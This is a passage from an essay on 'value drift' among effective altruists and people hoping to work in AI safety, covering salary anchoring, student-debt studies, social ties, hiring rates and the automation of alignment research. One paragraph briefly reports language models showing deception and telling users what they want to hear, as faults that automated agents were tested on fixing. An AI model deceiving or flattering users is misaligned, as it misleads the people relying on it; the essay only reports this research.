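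Maya also differs from everyone in these surveys because she still has her job. Nothing forces her to lower her demands, and comparing the offer with her current pay isn't necessarily a mistake, since she would give up $70,000 a year. If she refuses, it's hard for others to tell whether she is anchored to her current salary or has thought the offer through. It would be easier to tell if she had already lost that salary and still refused.

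No published study seems to have tested salary anchoring among people who plan to enter AI safety. Such a study wouldn't be hard to do. Researchers could ask new consultants for the lowest AI safety salary they would accept, then ask again every year and record their pay and spending. If the minimum rose with pay even among consultants whose spending hadn't changed, those consultants would be anchoring.

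### Does "enough" grow with income?

People with higher incomes think they need more. Stutzer, in *The Role of Income Aspirations in Individual Happiness*, found that the income people aspired to rose with their own income and with the average income in their community. At any given income, people with higher aspirations were less satisfied with their lives. According to the study's entry in the World Database of Happiness, interviewers in Switzerland asked 4,462 adults in 1992–94 what monthly pre-tax income would be sufficient for their household, and the average answer was about 4,400 Swiss francs.

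This fits the idea that Maya's sense of "enough" would rise with her salary at the firm, but it doesn't prove it. Stutzer compared different people, so the pattern may arise because people with expensive tastes or big families look for well-paid jobs. The answers also don't distinguish anchoring from real costs, since a person who says they need 6,000 francs may have a large mortgage or may just be used to having that much.

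In Joey Savoie's composite story, Alice spent the money she would have donated mostly on sensible things, so people who only watch for luxuries may not notice this kind of drift.

### What happens when students owe less

Student debt is a better test of whether fixed costs affect which jobs people choose, because two American universities changed how much students owed for reasons unrelated to the students' career plans.

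In *Constrained After College*, Rothstein and Rouse (2007) studied an unnamed university that was wealthy and highly selective. The university began replacing loans with grants for its poorest new students in 1998, and extended the policy to everyone on financial aid in 2001. Among students who needed aid, average debt fell from about $15,500 in the classes of 1999–2001 to less than $3,500 in the classes of 2005 and 2006. Rothstein and Rouse compared students with similar family finances before and after the change, and used students without aid to account for changes in the job market.

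An extra $10,000 of debt made graduates an estimated 5–6 percentage points less likely to start work in a nonprofit, government or education job. Only about 17% took such jobs, so this is a large effect. The same extra debt also went with starting salaries about $2,000 higher, though that estimate is less certain. Repaying $10,000 over ten years costs about $1,380 a year, and an extra $2,000 of salary is about $1,340 after tax at 33%. On average, then, graduates seem to have chosen jobs that paid about enough more to cover the extra repayments.

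In standard economic theory, debt should hardly matter here, because it amounts to little more than 1% of a typical graduate's lifetime earnings. Rothstein and Rouse offer two explanations for why it does matter: graduates may dislike owing money, or they may be short of cash early in their careers and unable to borrow cheaply.

Rothstein and Rouse examined gifts to the university, which asked final-year students to pledge an amount for each of the next five years. Students with more debt were just as likely to make a pledge, but more likely to fall short of it in the first year after graduating. They took this as tentative evidence that graduates hadn't foreseen how short of cash they would be. But the average gift that year was only $21, so lack of cash can't be the whole explanation.

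More than half of the effect came from education jobs. Debt seems to have steered graduates away from the lowest-paid work, but it made little difference to how many went into consulting, banking or finance. The results are therefore less alarming for people at firms like Maya's than they first appear.

Field (2009), in *Educational debt burden and career choice*, used a lottery at New York University's law school that assigned students to one of two aid packages with the same monetary value. With one package, students took out a loan, which the school paid off if they worked in public-interest law. With the other, the school paid their tuition from the start, and they had to pay it back if they didn't work in public-interest law. Under both packages, the school covered tuition for public-interest lawyers, and the others paid their own.

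The students who started without a loan went into public-interest law at a rate 36–45% higher than the others. This is a relative difference, so a rise from 20% to 28% would count as 40%. When the school announced the lottery results before students enrolled, those who had won tuition assistance were twice as likely to enroll, so the two groups who enrolled in those years may have differed in more than their aid.

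The packages in Field's study were worth the same, so a tighter budget doesn't easily explain the result. It points to a dislike of debt, whereas Rothstein and Rouse lean towards a shortage of cash. Both explanations may be right. If Maya is short of cash, savings or a cheaper flat would solve the problem, but if she mainly hates owing or losing money, how her employer presents the money also matters.

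That makes Field's lottery the closest of these studies to a test of deferred pay. Students with tuition assistance would have gone into debt by leaving public-interest law, much as Maya would lose $90,000 by leaving the firm. She may find it harder to give up bonuses she already thinks of as hers than to turn down a promise of the same amount. This is only an analogy, and nobody seems to have tested whether deferred bonuses or unvested shares keep people out of AI safety.

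In the State Bar of California's 2019 *California Law Student Survey*, students overwhelmingly described debt as an obstacle to public-interest careers. Of the 416 students who had started law school intending to do public-interest work, 49% had changed their minds. Among those in at least their third year, 57% had. The survey is weaker evidence than the two experiments, because debt is also a respectable reason to give for taking a corporate job.

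### How large is the pay cut?

AI safety differs from legal aid in that some of its jobs pay very well, particularly those at large AI companies. Whether Maya faces a pay cut depends on where she wants to go. With the same salary and tax rate as before, four different offers would leave her with these amounts each year, before donations:

| Salary offered | Change from $180,000 | Left over if she spends $50,000 | Left over if she spends $85,000 |
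|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | −56% | $6,000 | −$29,000 |
| $110,000 | −39% | $27,000 | −$8,000 |
| $150,000 | −17% | $55,000 | $20,000 |
| $250,000 | +39% | $125,000 | $90,000 |

If she lives on $50,000, she can afford to take any of these jobs, and only anchoring or the deferred bonuses would make pay an obstacle. If she spends $85,000, she can afford to take only the two best-paid. Job adverts often give a salary range, so someone in her position can do this calculation years before applying.

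Pay may therefore affect where people end up in AI safety more than whether they return. A consultant with expensive habits could still move to an AI company's safety team but rule out a small nonprofit or a government institute. A count of returners would include her, even if she had originally planned to work in policy.

Employers have seen low pay put people off. In 2017, 80,000 Hours talked in depth with five people about joining its staff. Four were worried about the salaries at first, but were reassured to hear about a raise earlier that year. The organisation concluded that it might have missed out on other staff before the raise. Even afterwards, it thought its pay was arguably in the bottom 30% of American nonprofits of its size and didn't easily cover living close to a downtown office in the San Francisco Bay Area.

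The pay was still low even for a nonprofit, so those four people can't have been holding out for a technology company salary. They may just have wanted to be able to pay their rent. But five people is a tiny sample, and all of them had reached serious talks about a job, so the sample leaves out anyone who saw the salaries and decided not to get in touch.

### The case for saving first

A few years of high pay can also make a later pay cut easier. Even the Maya with the expensive flat takes home $41,000 a year more than she spends. If she saves all of that for two years, she will have $82,000, enough to cover an $8,000 shortfall at the policy institute for ten years. She could also use the money to pay off student loans. Results from the university that replaced loans with grants suggest that being free of debt might make low-paid work more attractive, but its students were choosing their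 first jobs and hadn't spent four years getting used to a consultant's salary to clear the debt.

In the New Jersey survey, however, unemployed people with at least $100,000 in savings wanted significantly higher pay than other unemployed people, even allowing for what they used to earn. Each extra $10,000 of severance pay raised the minimum pay people would accept by about 0.9%. People with savings of $10,000 or more did lower their minimum over time, possibly because the money was running out.

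Saving may still be a good idea for someone who wants to work on AI safety. Savings let people be choosier about jobs, and most unemployed people use that freedom to wait for better pay. Maya could use it to accept lower pay for work she cares about, if she still wants to do that work when she has the money.

Low pay can weaken people's commitments too. A commenter on Savoie's post recalled taking a pay cut around 2011 to join a start-up while their partner was in graduate school. The couple donated nothing for a year, and the commenter thought it would have been easy to drift away.

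## Do workplaces, friends and family change what people want?

Money plays only a small part in Joey Savoie's story of Alice, the EA student who became a consultant and ended up giving away a little over 1% of her income. At most steps the people around her matter more than her pay:

| What happens to Alice | What is acting on her |
|---|---|
| She spends a summer at an EA organisation, and her student group declines while she's away | Losing a community |
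| She has a hard year of study and decides not to restart the group | Workload |
| She starts seeing someone who doesn't share her interest in charity, and gradually stops reading about EA | Her partner |
| She takes a consulting job, partly because her boyfriend's family would approve of it | Her partner's family |
| She spends her first pay on moving out, then on savings | New expenses |
| She comes to see EA as something she did in college, like playing a sport | Her other identities |

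Nobody argued Alice out of her beliefs. Savoie wrote that each of her choices made sense at the time, and that many followed standard EA advice. For example, Alice put off restarting the group because she thought good results would help her do more good later.

By the time Alice joins the consulting firm, she has lost her group, stopped reading about EA and begun to sense that she isn't committed to it. The job is at least partly a result of her drift. But someone comparing her at 30 with a classmate who went to work for a charity might blame the firm for the whole difference.

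One of Savoie's readers knew a couple in a similar position. One partner wanted to do the most useful work they could. The other was unhappy that they weren't aiming for a well-paid profession, partly because the unhappy partner's family wanted a high earner. The reader called dating people outside EA "dangerous". Others thought this sounded like a cult, and one suggested that a partner might not need to belong to EA as long as they supported the sacrifices involved.

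### How a small absence can grow

Another reader proposed a feedback loop. Someone does less for EA for a while, perhaps by chance, and starts to feel that they aren't "EA enough". They feel like an impostor at events, so they go to fewer. They then see less of their EA friends, lose motivation, do even less for EA and feel even more like an impostor.

The damage depends on how many further absences each absence causes. Suppose a project at work makes Maya miss two events, and each missed event makes her skip another half an event on average. She misses four events in all (2 + 1 + 0.5 + …), and then the effect dies out. If each missed event leads her to skip at least one more, she keeps withdrawing until there are no events left to skip. So the same busy month could be harmless for one person but lead another to start leaving.

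The reader called the loop a guess, and nobody seems to have measured its strength, but its individual links have some support. In a study of religious affiliation quoted by West, researchers found that people were more likely to change or abandon their faith after disruptions like marriage, divorce or moving. Moving doesn't give people new arguments against their religion, so losing their congregation may partly explain the change.

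This process can also reverse. Marisa Jurczyk interviewed an EA member who had moved away from a city with a large EA population and said that among different people "different parts of me took over". After returning, this person heard what their friends were working on, felt that they weren't doing anything good with their own life, and got involved again. This is only one case, but it would be hard to explain if the person's values had simply faded with age.

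### Why do people leave, according to those who stayed?

Several researchers have asked why people leave EA or lose interest in it. Each way of asking produced a different top answer:

| Source | Who answered | Whom they described | Most common reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 EA Survey | up to about 420 people who knew someone who had disengaged | that person | lack of interest or motivation (31%) |
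| 2019 EA Survey | people who had become less interested in the past year | themselves | too busy (18%) |
| West's interviews | about 20 people, mostly organisers of groups outside universities | people who had left | couldn't find a way to contribute (11 people) |
| Jurczyk's interviews | 18 current members | themselves and others | losing their connection with the community (15 people) |

The first row comes from the 27% of respondents who said they knew someone who had once been engaged and no longer was. That figure isn't an estimate of how many people leave. Among respondents who knew more than ten EA members well enough to ask a favour, 72% knew someone who had disengaged, compared with almost none of those who knew no members that well.

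After lack of interest, the reasons these respondents chose most often were bad experiences with other members (30%), a lack of concrete opportunities (28%), a lack of friends or a community interested in EA (25%) and changes in life circumstances (21%). Respondents could pick more than one reason, and the top four are close together. The survey team warned that the answers describe people whom respondents considered a good fit for EA, so they may under-represent people who left because they disagreed with its ideas.

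Lack of interest is the closest of these reasons to value drift, but a friend who stops coming to events because of a quarrel, a baby or a new job may also seem to have lost interest. Respondents were less likely to choose lack of interest when the person who left had been very highly engaged. In those cases, they more often chose life changes or bad experiences, or said they didn't know.

People gave kinder explanations for their own loss of interest than for other people's. Those whose own interest had fallen most often wrote that they had become too busy, followed by disagreeing with the community's choice of causes (12%) and feeling they had little more to gain from EA (10%). Perhaps people prefer to think of themselves as busy and of others as uninterested. But the answers aren't directly comparable, because respondents explained their own loss of interest in their own words and ticked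 boxes to explain other people's. Their own answers were also about losing some interest, which is far short of leaving.

West's interviews let people answer freely. They most often mentioned a lack of ways to contribute, which the next section covers. Nine mentioned poor cultural fit, disagreement over causes or personal conflict. Seven described a big event, such as moving or having a child, that led someone to take what was meant to be a temporary break and never rejoin. Five mentioned burnout or mental health. One interviewee thought that personal conflict almost always plays a part when a heavily involved member leaves.

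None of West's four categories is a change in values. That is mildly reassuring, but group organisers would notice an argument or a house move more easily than a slow loss of concern for strangers. David Moss, who works on the EA Survey, questioned whether the people West had been told to talk to knew much about retention. Another reader pointed out that someone who "can't find a way to contribute" might have left to do something useful elsewhere, as Maya the civil servant did.

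#### What keeps people involved

There is more agreement about why people stay. In the 2019 EA Survey, respondents could choose up to three things that were important for keeping them in EA. The most common choices were personal contacts (43%), local groups (27%) and the blog Slate Star Codex (21%). Twelve of West's interviewees said people stay because of friends and community, seven mentioned career benefits, and only six mentioned wanting to have an impact.

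At a consulting firm, Maya would have less time with her friends and less career incentive to keep up her EA contacts. Those contacts may help someone at a charity or an AI safety organisation get their next job, but they won't help her become a manager at the firm. Six interviewees also said that responsibilities and recognition keep people involved, and she would get most of both from her employer.

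However, looking only at people who stayed can't show whether friends kept them. If 43% of those who left had also had close friends in EA, the friendships wouldn't explain who left. One of the studies West collected, by Doug McAdam, makes this kind of comparison among people who signed up for Freedom Summer. Those who went had belonged to more organisations, been more active in civil rights before and had stronger ties to other participants than those who withdrew. The project didn't create those ties, because they existed before the summer began, but people who made friends in the movement may also have been more committed to start with.

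Three of the eighteen people Jurczyk interviewed felt they had drifted from EA values. One blamed conflict with other members, another burnout, and the third both burnout and moving away. None of the three worked in a job directly related to EA, while ten of the other fifteen did. If drift had nothing to do with where people worked, the chance that all three would come from the eight people outside such jobs is about 7%. This fits the idea that working elsewhere raises the risk of drift, but it fits equally well with less committed people taking other jobs. Some of the eight were also students.

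#### Asking the people who left

In her author's note to *Value Drift in the Effective Altruism Movement*, Jurczyk recommended interviewing or surveying people who have left. Rethink Priorities has since tried to do this, aiming to recruit up to 200 people who had either encountered EA and decided not to engage, or engaged and then disengaged. It excluded people who were still meaningfully involved, because they are easier to find and would have made up most of the sample. It doesn't seem to have published any results yet.

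If few respondents to this survey say that their values changed, that won't show that such people are rare. Rethink Priorities relied partly on current members to pass the survey on to people they knew, so it will have missed many people who no longer have friends in EA. As thanks, it let each respondent direct $100 to a charity of their choice, which appeals most to people who still care about giving. Both choices make the survey more likely to include people who quarrelled with the community than people whose altruism faded.

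### Does having children make people drift?

Savoie listed marriage and children among the life changes that often came before drift. The mother who objected to his term "value drift" suspected that other members' assumptions about her could be self-fulfilling.

In his reply, Savoie agreed that it was "clearly incorrect" to assume that someone will drift after having children. He said that the parents he had spoken to in EA were unusually reflective about how children had affected them, and that a couple who had always planned to have children and rearrange their lives hadn't drifted by doing so. But he defended paying some attention to life changes, and compared this to noticing when someone stops turning up. A person who discovered EA last week and then disappears for two weeks may well not come back, while nobody would worry about the same absence in someone who had been a member for several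 years.

His comparison supports the mother's complaint more than his own argument. Some of these people had known her for a long time, so by his reasoning they should have put more weight on her record than on her having a baby. They also didn't make the same assumption about the baby's father.

Ten of Jurczyk's eighteen interviewees said that starting a family had made them or others less interested in EA, or might do so. One said they would happily give more than 10% of their income, but not if it meant sacrificing things for their children. Another said that a family limited what they could do but hadn't changed their aim. The first parent has ranked their values differently from how a childless donor might, while the second has the same values but less room to act on them. A survey that measured only hours and donations would not distinguish between these two cases.

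Both explanations can be true of the same person. A new mother may stop going to evening events because she has no time, then find a year later, when she has time again, that nobody invites her. Seven of West's interviewees described people who stepped back after some life event and never rejoined. That would fit this sequence, but West doesn't report whether anyone had tried to bring them back. Researchers could separate the two explanations by sending organisers descriptions of members who differ only in sex and in whether they have a new baby, and asking whom they would tell about a job. If organisers chose the mothers less often, the mothers' own lack of time couldn't be the reason.

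### Do jobs change people's values or attract people who already hold them?

Adults' values are fairly stable. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed thousands of New Zealanders for three years and found that people largely kept their positions relative to one another. Someone who cared about equality more than most usually still did three years later.

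That kind of stability is less comforting for someone with unusual values. Suppose people's scores for concern about strangers have a correlation of 0.7 over eight years (a correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position). At 23 Maya scores two standard deviations above average, in roughly the top 2%. People who start there will score 1.4 standard deviations above average eight years later, on average, which is still in the top 8%. Only about one in five will score as high as before. Some of this change would be measurement error, since people often get extreme scores on days when they feel unusually strongly. But values could still weaken in most of the people who had planned their lives around them, even if they were stable for almost everybody.

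It's harder to show that a workplace causes such a change. Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues (2014) tried to separate selection from socialisation in *Value Stability and Change During Self-Chosen Life Transitions*. They tracked the values of new police recruits, psychology and business students, and Poles who had moved to Britain. In all three groups, people's values suited their new surroundings soon after they arrived, so they had largely chosen places that fitted them. The migrants, whose lives had changed in the most ways, showed a clearer shift in values to fit their surroundings.

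By that standard, joining a consulting firm in the city where you already live should change your values only slightly. Moving to a new city for the job, working until nine and replacing most of your friends looks more like migration. But three groups are too few to establish a rule, and people who move to another country differ from police recruits in many other ways.

The evidence on friends has a similar problem. Marisa Jurczyk cites *Connected*, by Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler, for the claim that people's social networks change their values, and that even friends of friends can have an influence. Christakis and Fowler had reported, for example, that obesity spreads between friends. But friends also resemble each other because they chose each other and live in similar places. Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008) used similar methods in *Detecting implausible social network effects in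 acne, height, and headaches* and found that teenagers' height also appeared to spread between friends. Having a tall friend doesn't make anyone taller, so these methods can make shared circumstances look like influence.

People's reasons for joining EA may matter more than the average effect. In interviews for a research project, Moss found that some members had always been motivated by EA's ideas, while others had joined because their friends did. He thought the second group were much more likely to drift once the social pressure on them changed, and that this explained many of the cases he had seen. People in this group often held senior positions in EA organisations, while those who had always believed in the ideas were often working alone on whatever they thought most useful.

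If Moss is right, a senior job at an EA organisation is weak evidence of how someone would cope at a bank. Someone who has always been surrounded by other altruists doesn't know which group they belong to. Todd's advice that social integration keeps people involved could still be correct for both groups, since the members who depend most on their friends will stay as long as they have those friends.

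A job could also change people through what they do all day. Jurczyk points to research suggesting that people infer their values partly from their actions, so someone who volunteers only to meet a school requirement may come to care about the cause. This is probably the result Savoie's critic meant when she wrote that action changes before values do. A consultant spends most of her waking hours acting as if she cares about her clients' profits, and Bliss's law students started to believe their own interview answers after much less time than that.

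### Do AI companies change how their staff see the risks?

AI safety researchers at companies that build AI have taken up impact-focused work, at least in their own view, but some people worry that these workplaces change minds the most. In an EA Forum post, one writer advised software engineers never to work at a company developing the most advanced models, arguing that pressure to build more capable systems can distort everything employees "think, do, and say". The writer cited Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, as someone who had noticed this first-hand.

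The proposed mechanism is gradual. Companies most readily support safety research that also improves their products, such as training chatbots on human feedback. Researchers who do that work get resources and respect, while those who think the company should stop building larger models do not. After a few years, researchers may come to see the supported work as the most sensible kind.

The writer also mentioned that many safety-focused people had left OpenAI for various reasons, and some of them evidently hadn't adopted the company's view. Such departures could make a company seem to change people's minds even if it doesn't. If 50 of 100 employees are very worried about AI and 20 of those 50 resign, the worried share falls from 50% to 37.5% without anyone changing their opinion.

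Joe Carlsmith is a useful test of the argument because he discussed it publicly before making the move. He left the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and in November 2025 was about to join Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude. In announcing the move, Carlsmith (2025) discussed the case for and against safety-focused people working at companies like Anthropic. He accepted the concern that a job there can restrict or distort what people tell the public, and thought it applied especially to someone used to writing publicly, as he was.

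That concern is about candour, though, and people can keep quiet about a belief without losing it. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* who held shares in Anthropic went further and admitted to being biased "in a ton of ways". They listed their social environment, a stable and prestigious job, fear of hurting people's feelings and the appeal of being in the know, but were sure that the value of their shares had almost nothing to do with it.

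The commenter was defending themselves against a charge of financial bias, but they conceded something close to the forum writer's main point. They may be wrong about the shares, because people often can't tell what influences them, and being swayed by friends is more flattering than being swayed by money. But a person who gave up the shares and kept the job would still be exposed to everything else on the list.

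A change of mind at an AI company needn't be value drift either. Somebody who comes to believe that the company's safety methods work better than they had feared may care about preventing disasters as much as ever. They may also be right, because they can see experiments that outsiders can't. Researchers could distinguish learning from conformity by asking people with job offers to forecast specific developments in AI safety, then asking them again after two years, including those who turned the offer down. Employees who had become less worried had probably learned something if their forecasts had also become more accurate than those of the people who declined. Otherwise, conformity would be the better explanation. No such study seems to exist.

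### Can people foresee their own change?

Jurczyk's participants saw value drift as a serious risk for people in general, a smaller one for EA members and an even smaller one for themselves. Nine of the eighteen thought they were unlikely to drift, two accepted that their own risk was probably about average, and only one expected to leave. Jurczyk suspected a superiority bias, but the nine may have been right. Her participants were more involved than most members, and the average they had in mind, 40–50% over five years, came from early estimates that were probably too high for people like them.

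A broader reason to distrust such forecasts is that people may underestimate how much they will change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked some people how much they had changed over the past ten years and others how much they expected to change over the next ten. They compared the predictions of, say, 30-year-olds with what 40-year-olds remembered. Across personality, values and tastes, the older group remembered more change than the younger group expected. In one experiment, people would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but others would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier.

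The older group may have exaggerated how much they had changed, so Quoidbach and his colleagues checked this against a separate study that had measured the personalities of one group of Americans twice, about a decade apart. The measured change was close to what people remembered and larger than what people predicted. This is good evidence that people underestimated how much their personalities would change, but the check didn't cover values.

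Another objection is harder to answer, because it would apply even if everyone had perfect memory and judgement. Suppose Maya rates the importance of helping strangers at 5 out of 7, and knows that in ten years she is equally likely to rate it 4, 5 or 6. Her best guess of her future rating is 5, so a researcher who asks for it records a predicted change of zero. Ten years later, people like her will look back on an average change of two-thirds of a point in either direction, so the study would find an illusion even though Maya had made no mistake.

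This excuse works only when people can't guess which way they will change. If someone's altruism is already close to the top of the scale, it has more room to fall than to rise. A very committed student who expects to be equally committed at 35 is probably too optimistic, even if the average person in the experiments wasn't. She would do better to estimate how likely she is to care noticeably less, since an estimate of 20% or 40% can be checked against what happens to people like her.

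Even an accurate forecast wouldn't show whether the change is bad. One of Savoie's readers argued that when someone no longer supports an idea they thought was good three years earlier, the later opinion is more likely to be correct because they have learned more. Another described cases in which a young person would be dismayed by their future, but the older person has no regrets and says they have grown wiser. The older person does know more about careers and family life. But they also have a salary, a partner and friends that would be awkward to reconcile with the old plan, and they would probably feel wiser whether or not they were.

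## When do people stay away without losing their commitment?

Maya could still be at the consulting firm in 2032 without having changed her mind. She may have applied for fifteen AI policy jobs and got none of them, or spent years learning a skill that employers no longer need. She may be doing useful work that nobody labels AI safety, or she may still plan to move, two years later than she intended. A researcher who only checks whether she works at an AI safety organisation couldn't distinguish any of these cases from one in which she had stopped caring.

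### Nobody hires them

Few AI safety employers publish how many people they turn down, but some training programmes do. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers for its summer 2026 fellowship:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Applied to specific mentors | 804 | 36% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's group | 189 | 9% |
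| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

Maya would probably tick the policy and strategy track. Of the 445 people who did, 17 (3.8%) got an offer. Applicants could tick several tracks, so some of those 17 may have got offers for a different track.

Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* puts the acceptance rate at about 3.5% for its own research fellowship and 1–5% for many other AI safety programmes. An applicant's account, *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), reports that SPAR, a part-time programme, accepted about 18% of applicants in one recent round. Jobs can be just as competitive. One AI safety organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects role.

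The odds of getting a fellowship may not be getting worse. When a reader of the Pivotal post suggested that fellowships were becoming more competitive, the reply was a rough guess that acceptance rates had barely changed in two years, because the number of places had grown along with interest.

Selection also goes wrong. The SPAR applicant first got an email rejecting them from every project. Two mentors who had interviewed them then got in touch, surprised that they hadn't been accepted. The applicant contacted the organisers, who cleared up a misunderstanding about the selection process and gave them a place. If the mentors hadn't written, the application would have been another failed attempt.

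MATS turned away nearly 2,100 people in one round, while the whole field grew by the equivalent of about 700 full-time workers between 2022 and 2025. The field couldn't have taken everyone who wanted to join, even though some of the rejected applicants will get in elsewhere and departures open up more jobs.

One reason committed people stay away is a shortage of supervisors. In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS and found that senior researchers can mentor only a few juniors each before quality suffers, so organisations look for people who need little supervision. Organisations also give more weight to a recommendation from a known colleague who has worked with the candidate than to credentials, interviews or publications. Maya's best references will come from consulting partners who are unknown in AI safety.

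#### What experienced professionals ran into

Thirteen people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law and consulting said in interviews that entering AI safety was the most complicated career move they had made. The results, published on the EA Forum, come from interviews with 18 professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side.

One candidate went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven candidates came to feel they couldn't keep trying. At least three had already left stable, well-paid jobs to make the move, which suggests they didn't lack commitment.

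Five people on the hiring side described questions about values that really tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended and whether they knew the vocabulary. The Maya who moved to a city with no EA group could fail such a test because she has been away, even if her values haven't changed.

Employers had reasons for caution, since at one organisation some candidates with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials. The sample leans towards people who struggled, because most of the professionals got in touch after reading an earlier article about the same hiring problems. The interviewers didn't separate those who had eventually got in from those who were still trying.

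#### Telling rejection from lost interest

A record of job applications would identify many of these cases. Someone who has applied for ten suitable jobs in the past year and got none is still trying to return. In the 2019 EA Survey, a lack of opportunities was one of the most common reasons respondents gave for other people's disengagement.

People who have stopped applying are harder to classify. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, by someone who has been rejected several times, warns that rejection can drive motivated people out of AI safety entirely. The writer collected rejection letters from about 20 organisations and found that almost all of them told people to reapply, including people better suited to a different programme. If someone gets several of these letters in 2030 and has lost interest by 2032, a survey that year would record the value drift but not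 its cause.

MATS could test how often rejection keeps people away. In summer 2026 it made 126 offers and put another 63 people on a waiting list. Mentors preferred the people who got offers, but everyone in both groups had got further than 90% of applicants. If the people who never got off the waiting list were much less likely than those with offers to be applying for AI safety jobs three years later, rejection would probably be part of the reason.

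### How can good advice fail most people who follow it?

*Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* treats a career change as a bet. Someone leaves a stable job, lives on savings and applies to existing AI safety organisations. If the money runs out first, they go back to their old job. The bet is worth taking if their chance of success per application is higher than

p* = (c × r) / (n × g)

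Here c is the cost of searching for a year, n is the number of suitable openings a year, and g is how much better the new job is per year, counting pay, donations and the value the person puts on the good they would do. The discount rate, r, measures how much less they care about later years.

Suppose that searching costs Maya $120,000 a year in lost take-home pay and that she finds 24 suitable openings a year, so each application costs her $5,000. She thinks the new job would be worth $100,000 a year more to her than consulting, even after the pay cut. At a discount rate of one-third, that benefit is worth $300,000 to her now. She therefore breaks even if each application has a 1.7% chance of success.

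At a 1.7% chance per application, twelve applications in six months give her an 18% chance of getting a job. The bet just breaks even at that rate, yet it fails more than four times out of five. At 3.5% per application, the bet would clearly be worth taking, and she would still fail about two times in three.

Two of the assumptions are optimistic, according to the post. Her old employer may not take her back. Her applications also aren't really independent, because if a consultant's CV doesn't impress one policy institute, it probably won't impress the next.

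#### What is best for the field

The second part of the model covers how many people should try. It assumes a fixed number of jobs and employers who can always identify the best applicants. Each extra applicant slightly improves the best group that employers can hire, but also adds one more person who doesn't get a job. The field loses whatever that person would have donated during the search. The model leaves out their lost pay because it hurts them, not the field.

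Suppose there are ten jobs, and an average applicant would do $100,000 worth of good a year in one of them. If applicants don't differ enormously, adding one applicant to a pool of N raises the value of the ten hires by about $1 million ÷ N a year. Someone like Maya, who donates $18,000 a year, would give $9,000 less during a six-month search. If we count three years of benefit, the field keeps gaining from extra applicants until there are about 330, of whom 320 won't get one of the jobs.

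An adviser who persuaded all 330 people to apply would have done the right thing for the field, even though 97% of them would have failed. If a few applicants are many times better than the rest, even more failures are worthwhile, because each extra applicant might be one of those few. Nobody has measured how much applicants differ, so advisers can't know whether they are encouraging too many people or too few.

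People also may not stop applying at the right point. In one example from a revised version of the post, the ideal pool had about 11,600 applicants, but people acting on their own incentives would keep joining until there were more than 178,000. The exact figures depend on invented inputs. The gap arises because one more application takes an individual very little effort, while someone who gets a job mostly takes it from another good candidate.

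The model is too pessimistic about people who don't resign first. Maya can apply in the evenings, losing some sleep but without cutting her donations to the field. The model is also too optimistic about employers, as the SPAR mix-up shows. Neither objection undermines its main point that a high failure rate among people who try to enter AI safety doesn't show that they lacked commitment, or even that they got bad advice.

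### The field no longer needs what they learned

Anyone who trains now for a job in 2030 has to guess what employers will want. The people Teichman interviewed expected demand for juniors who mainly carry out technical work to fall within two to five years, as AI does more of it. They expected to need more people who can choose research directions, work with others and direct AI systems. Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that this change is already well under way, and that the field should stop funding people simply to implement ideas.

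There is now experimental evidence for this. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to fix ten known faults in language models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them and tried again. For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults.

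The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the humans were paid $150 an hour. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

The contest favored the agents, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150. But an employer deciding whether to hire a junior researcher doesn't need the contest to be fair. If $4 an hour buys 150 attempts, a person who has spent three years learning to make those attempts by hand has a weaker case for a job than they expected.

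Africa thinks people are still needed to turn vague worries about AI into precise questions, and doubted in March that this would change within 18 months. The experiment doesn't contradict that, because public tests had already made the question precise for each fault.

Some outside experience may have become more useful. Teichman's interviewees reported that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than juniors, because the seniors notice badly designed code. Putting safety measures into a company's products also takes engineering skills that people usually learn over years in industry, though AI companies tend to fill those jobs from their existing staff. In the 80,000 Hours interview from May 2026, Todd listed management, HR and accounting among the skills organisations most need. A consultant who has learned to run things might be in a better position in 2030 than an engineer who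 left for a machine-learning job at the same time.

These forecasts could be wrong too. When a reader asked how well MATS's similar 2024 report had held up, Teichman said nobody had formally checked. His impression was that the broad types of role were still right but the emphasis was shifting.

Researchers could test whether outdated skills keep people away by comparing people who were equally committed at the start but learned different skills, such as engineers and managers. If the engineers kept applying as often as the managers but got fewer offers, their skills would be the likely problem. If the engineers had stopped applying, researchers would need to find out whether they had given up on AI safety or had correctly guessed that nobody would hire them.

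### They do useful work that nobody counts

A count of people at AI safety organisations misses Maya the civil servant if her office's name doesn't mention safety. It could also miss someone who audits AI systems at a bank, or who stops a software company from releasing an AI system that leaks private data. The person who runs one list of AI safety vacancies finds that the hardest part is handling borderline jobs, such as building the data systems that companies use to train chatbots on human feedback.

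Some people create their own jobs. Five professionals in the EA Forum interviews had turned to independent projects after months of applications and courses, and three more were considering it. Some had set up consultancies or registered their own organisations. A list of staff at established organisations would leave them out.

Todd also suggests that people can help without changing careers by donating, spreading accurate ideas about AI and building political support for action. These can be valuable, but they make it very easy to count someone as a success, because almost anyone at a consulting firm can claim to spread ideas about AI.

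Donations are easier to check. Maya's $18,000 a year would pay about a sixth of the $110,000 salary she turned down at the policy institute. But money can't fully replace staff. Todd gives the example of METR, which tests advanced AI models. It has about 30 promising projects but only enough staff for one or two a quarter, so a donation helps only if METR can find someone to hire.

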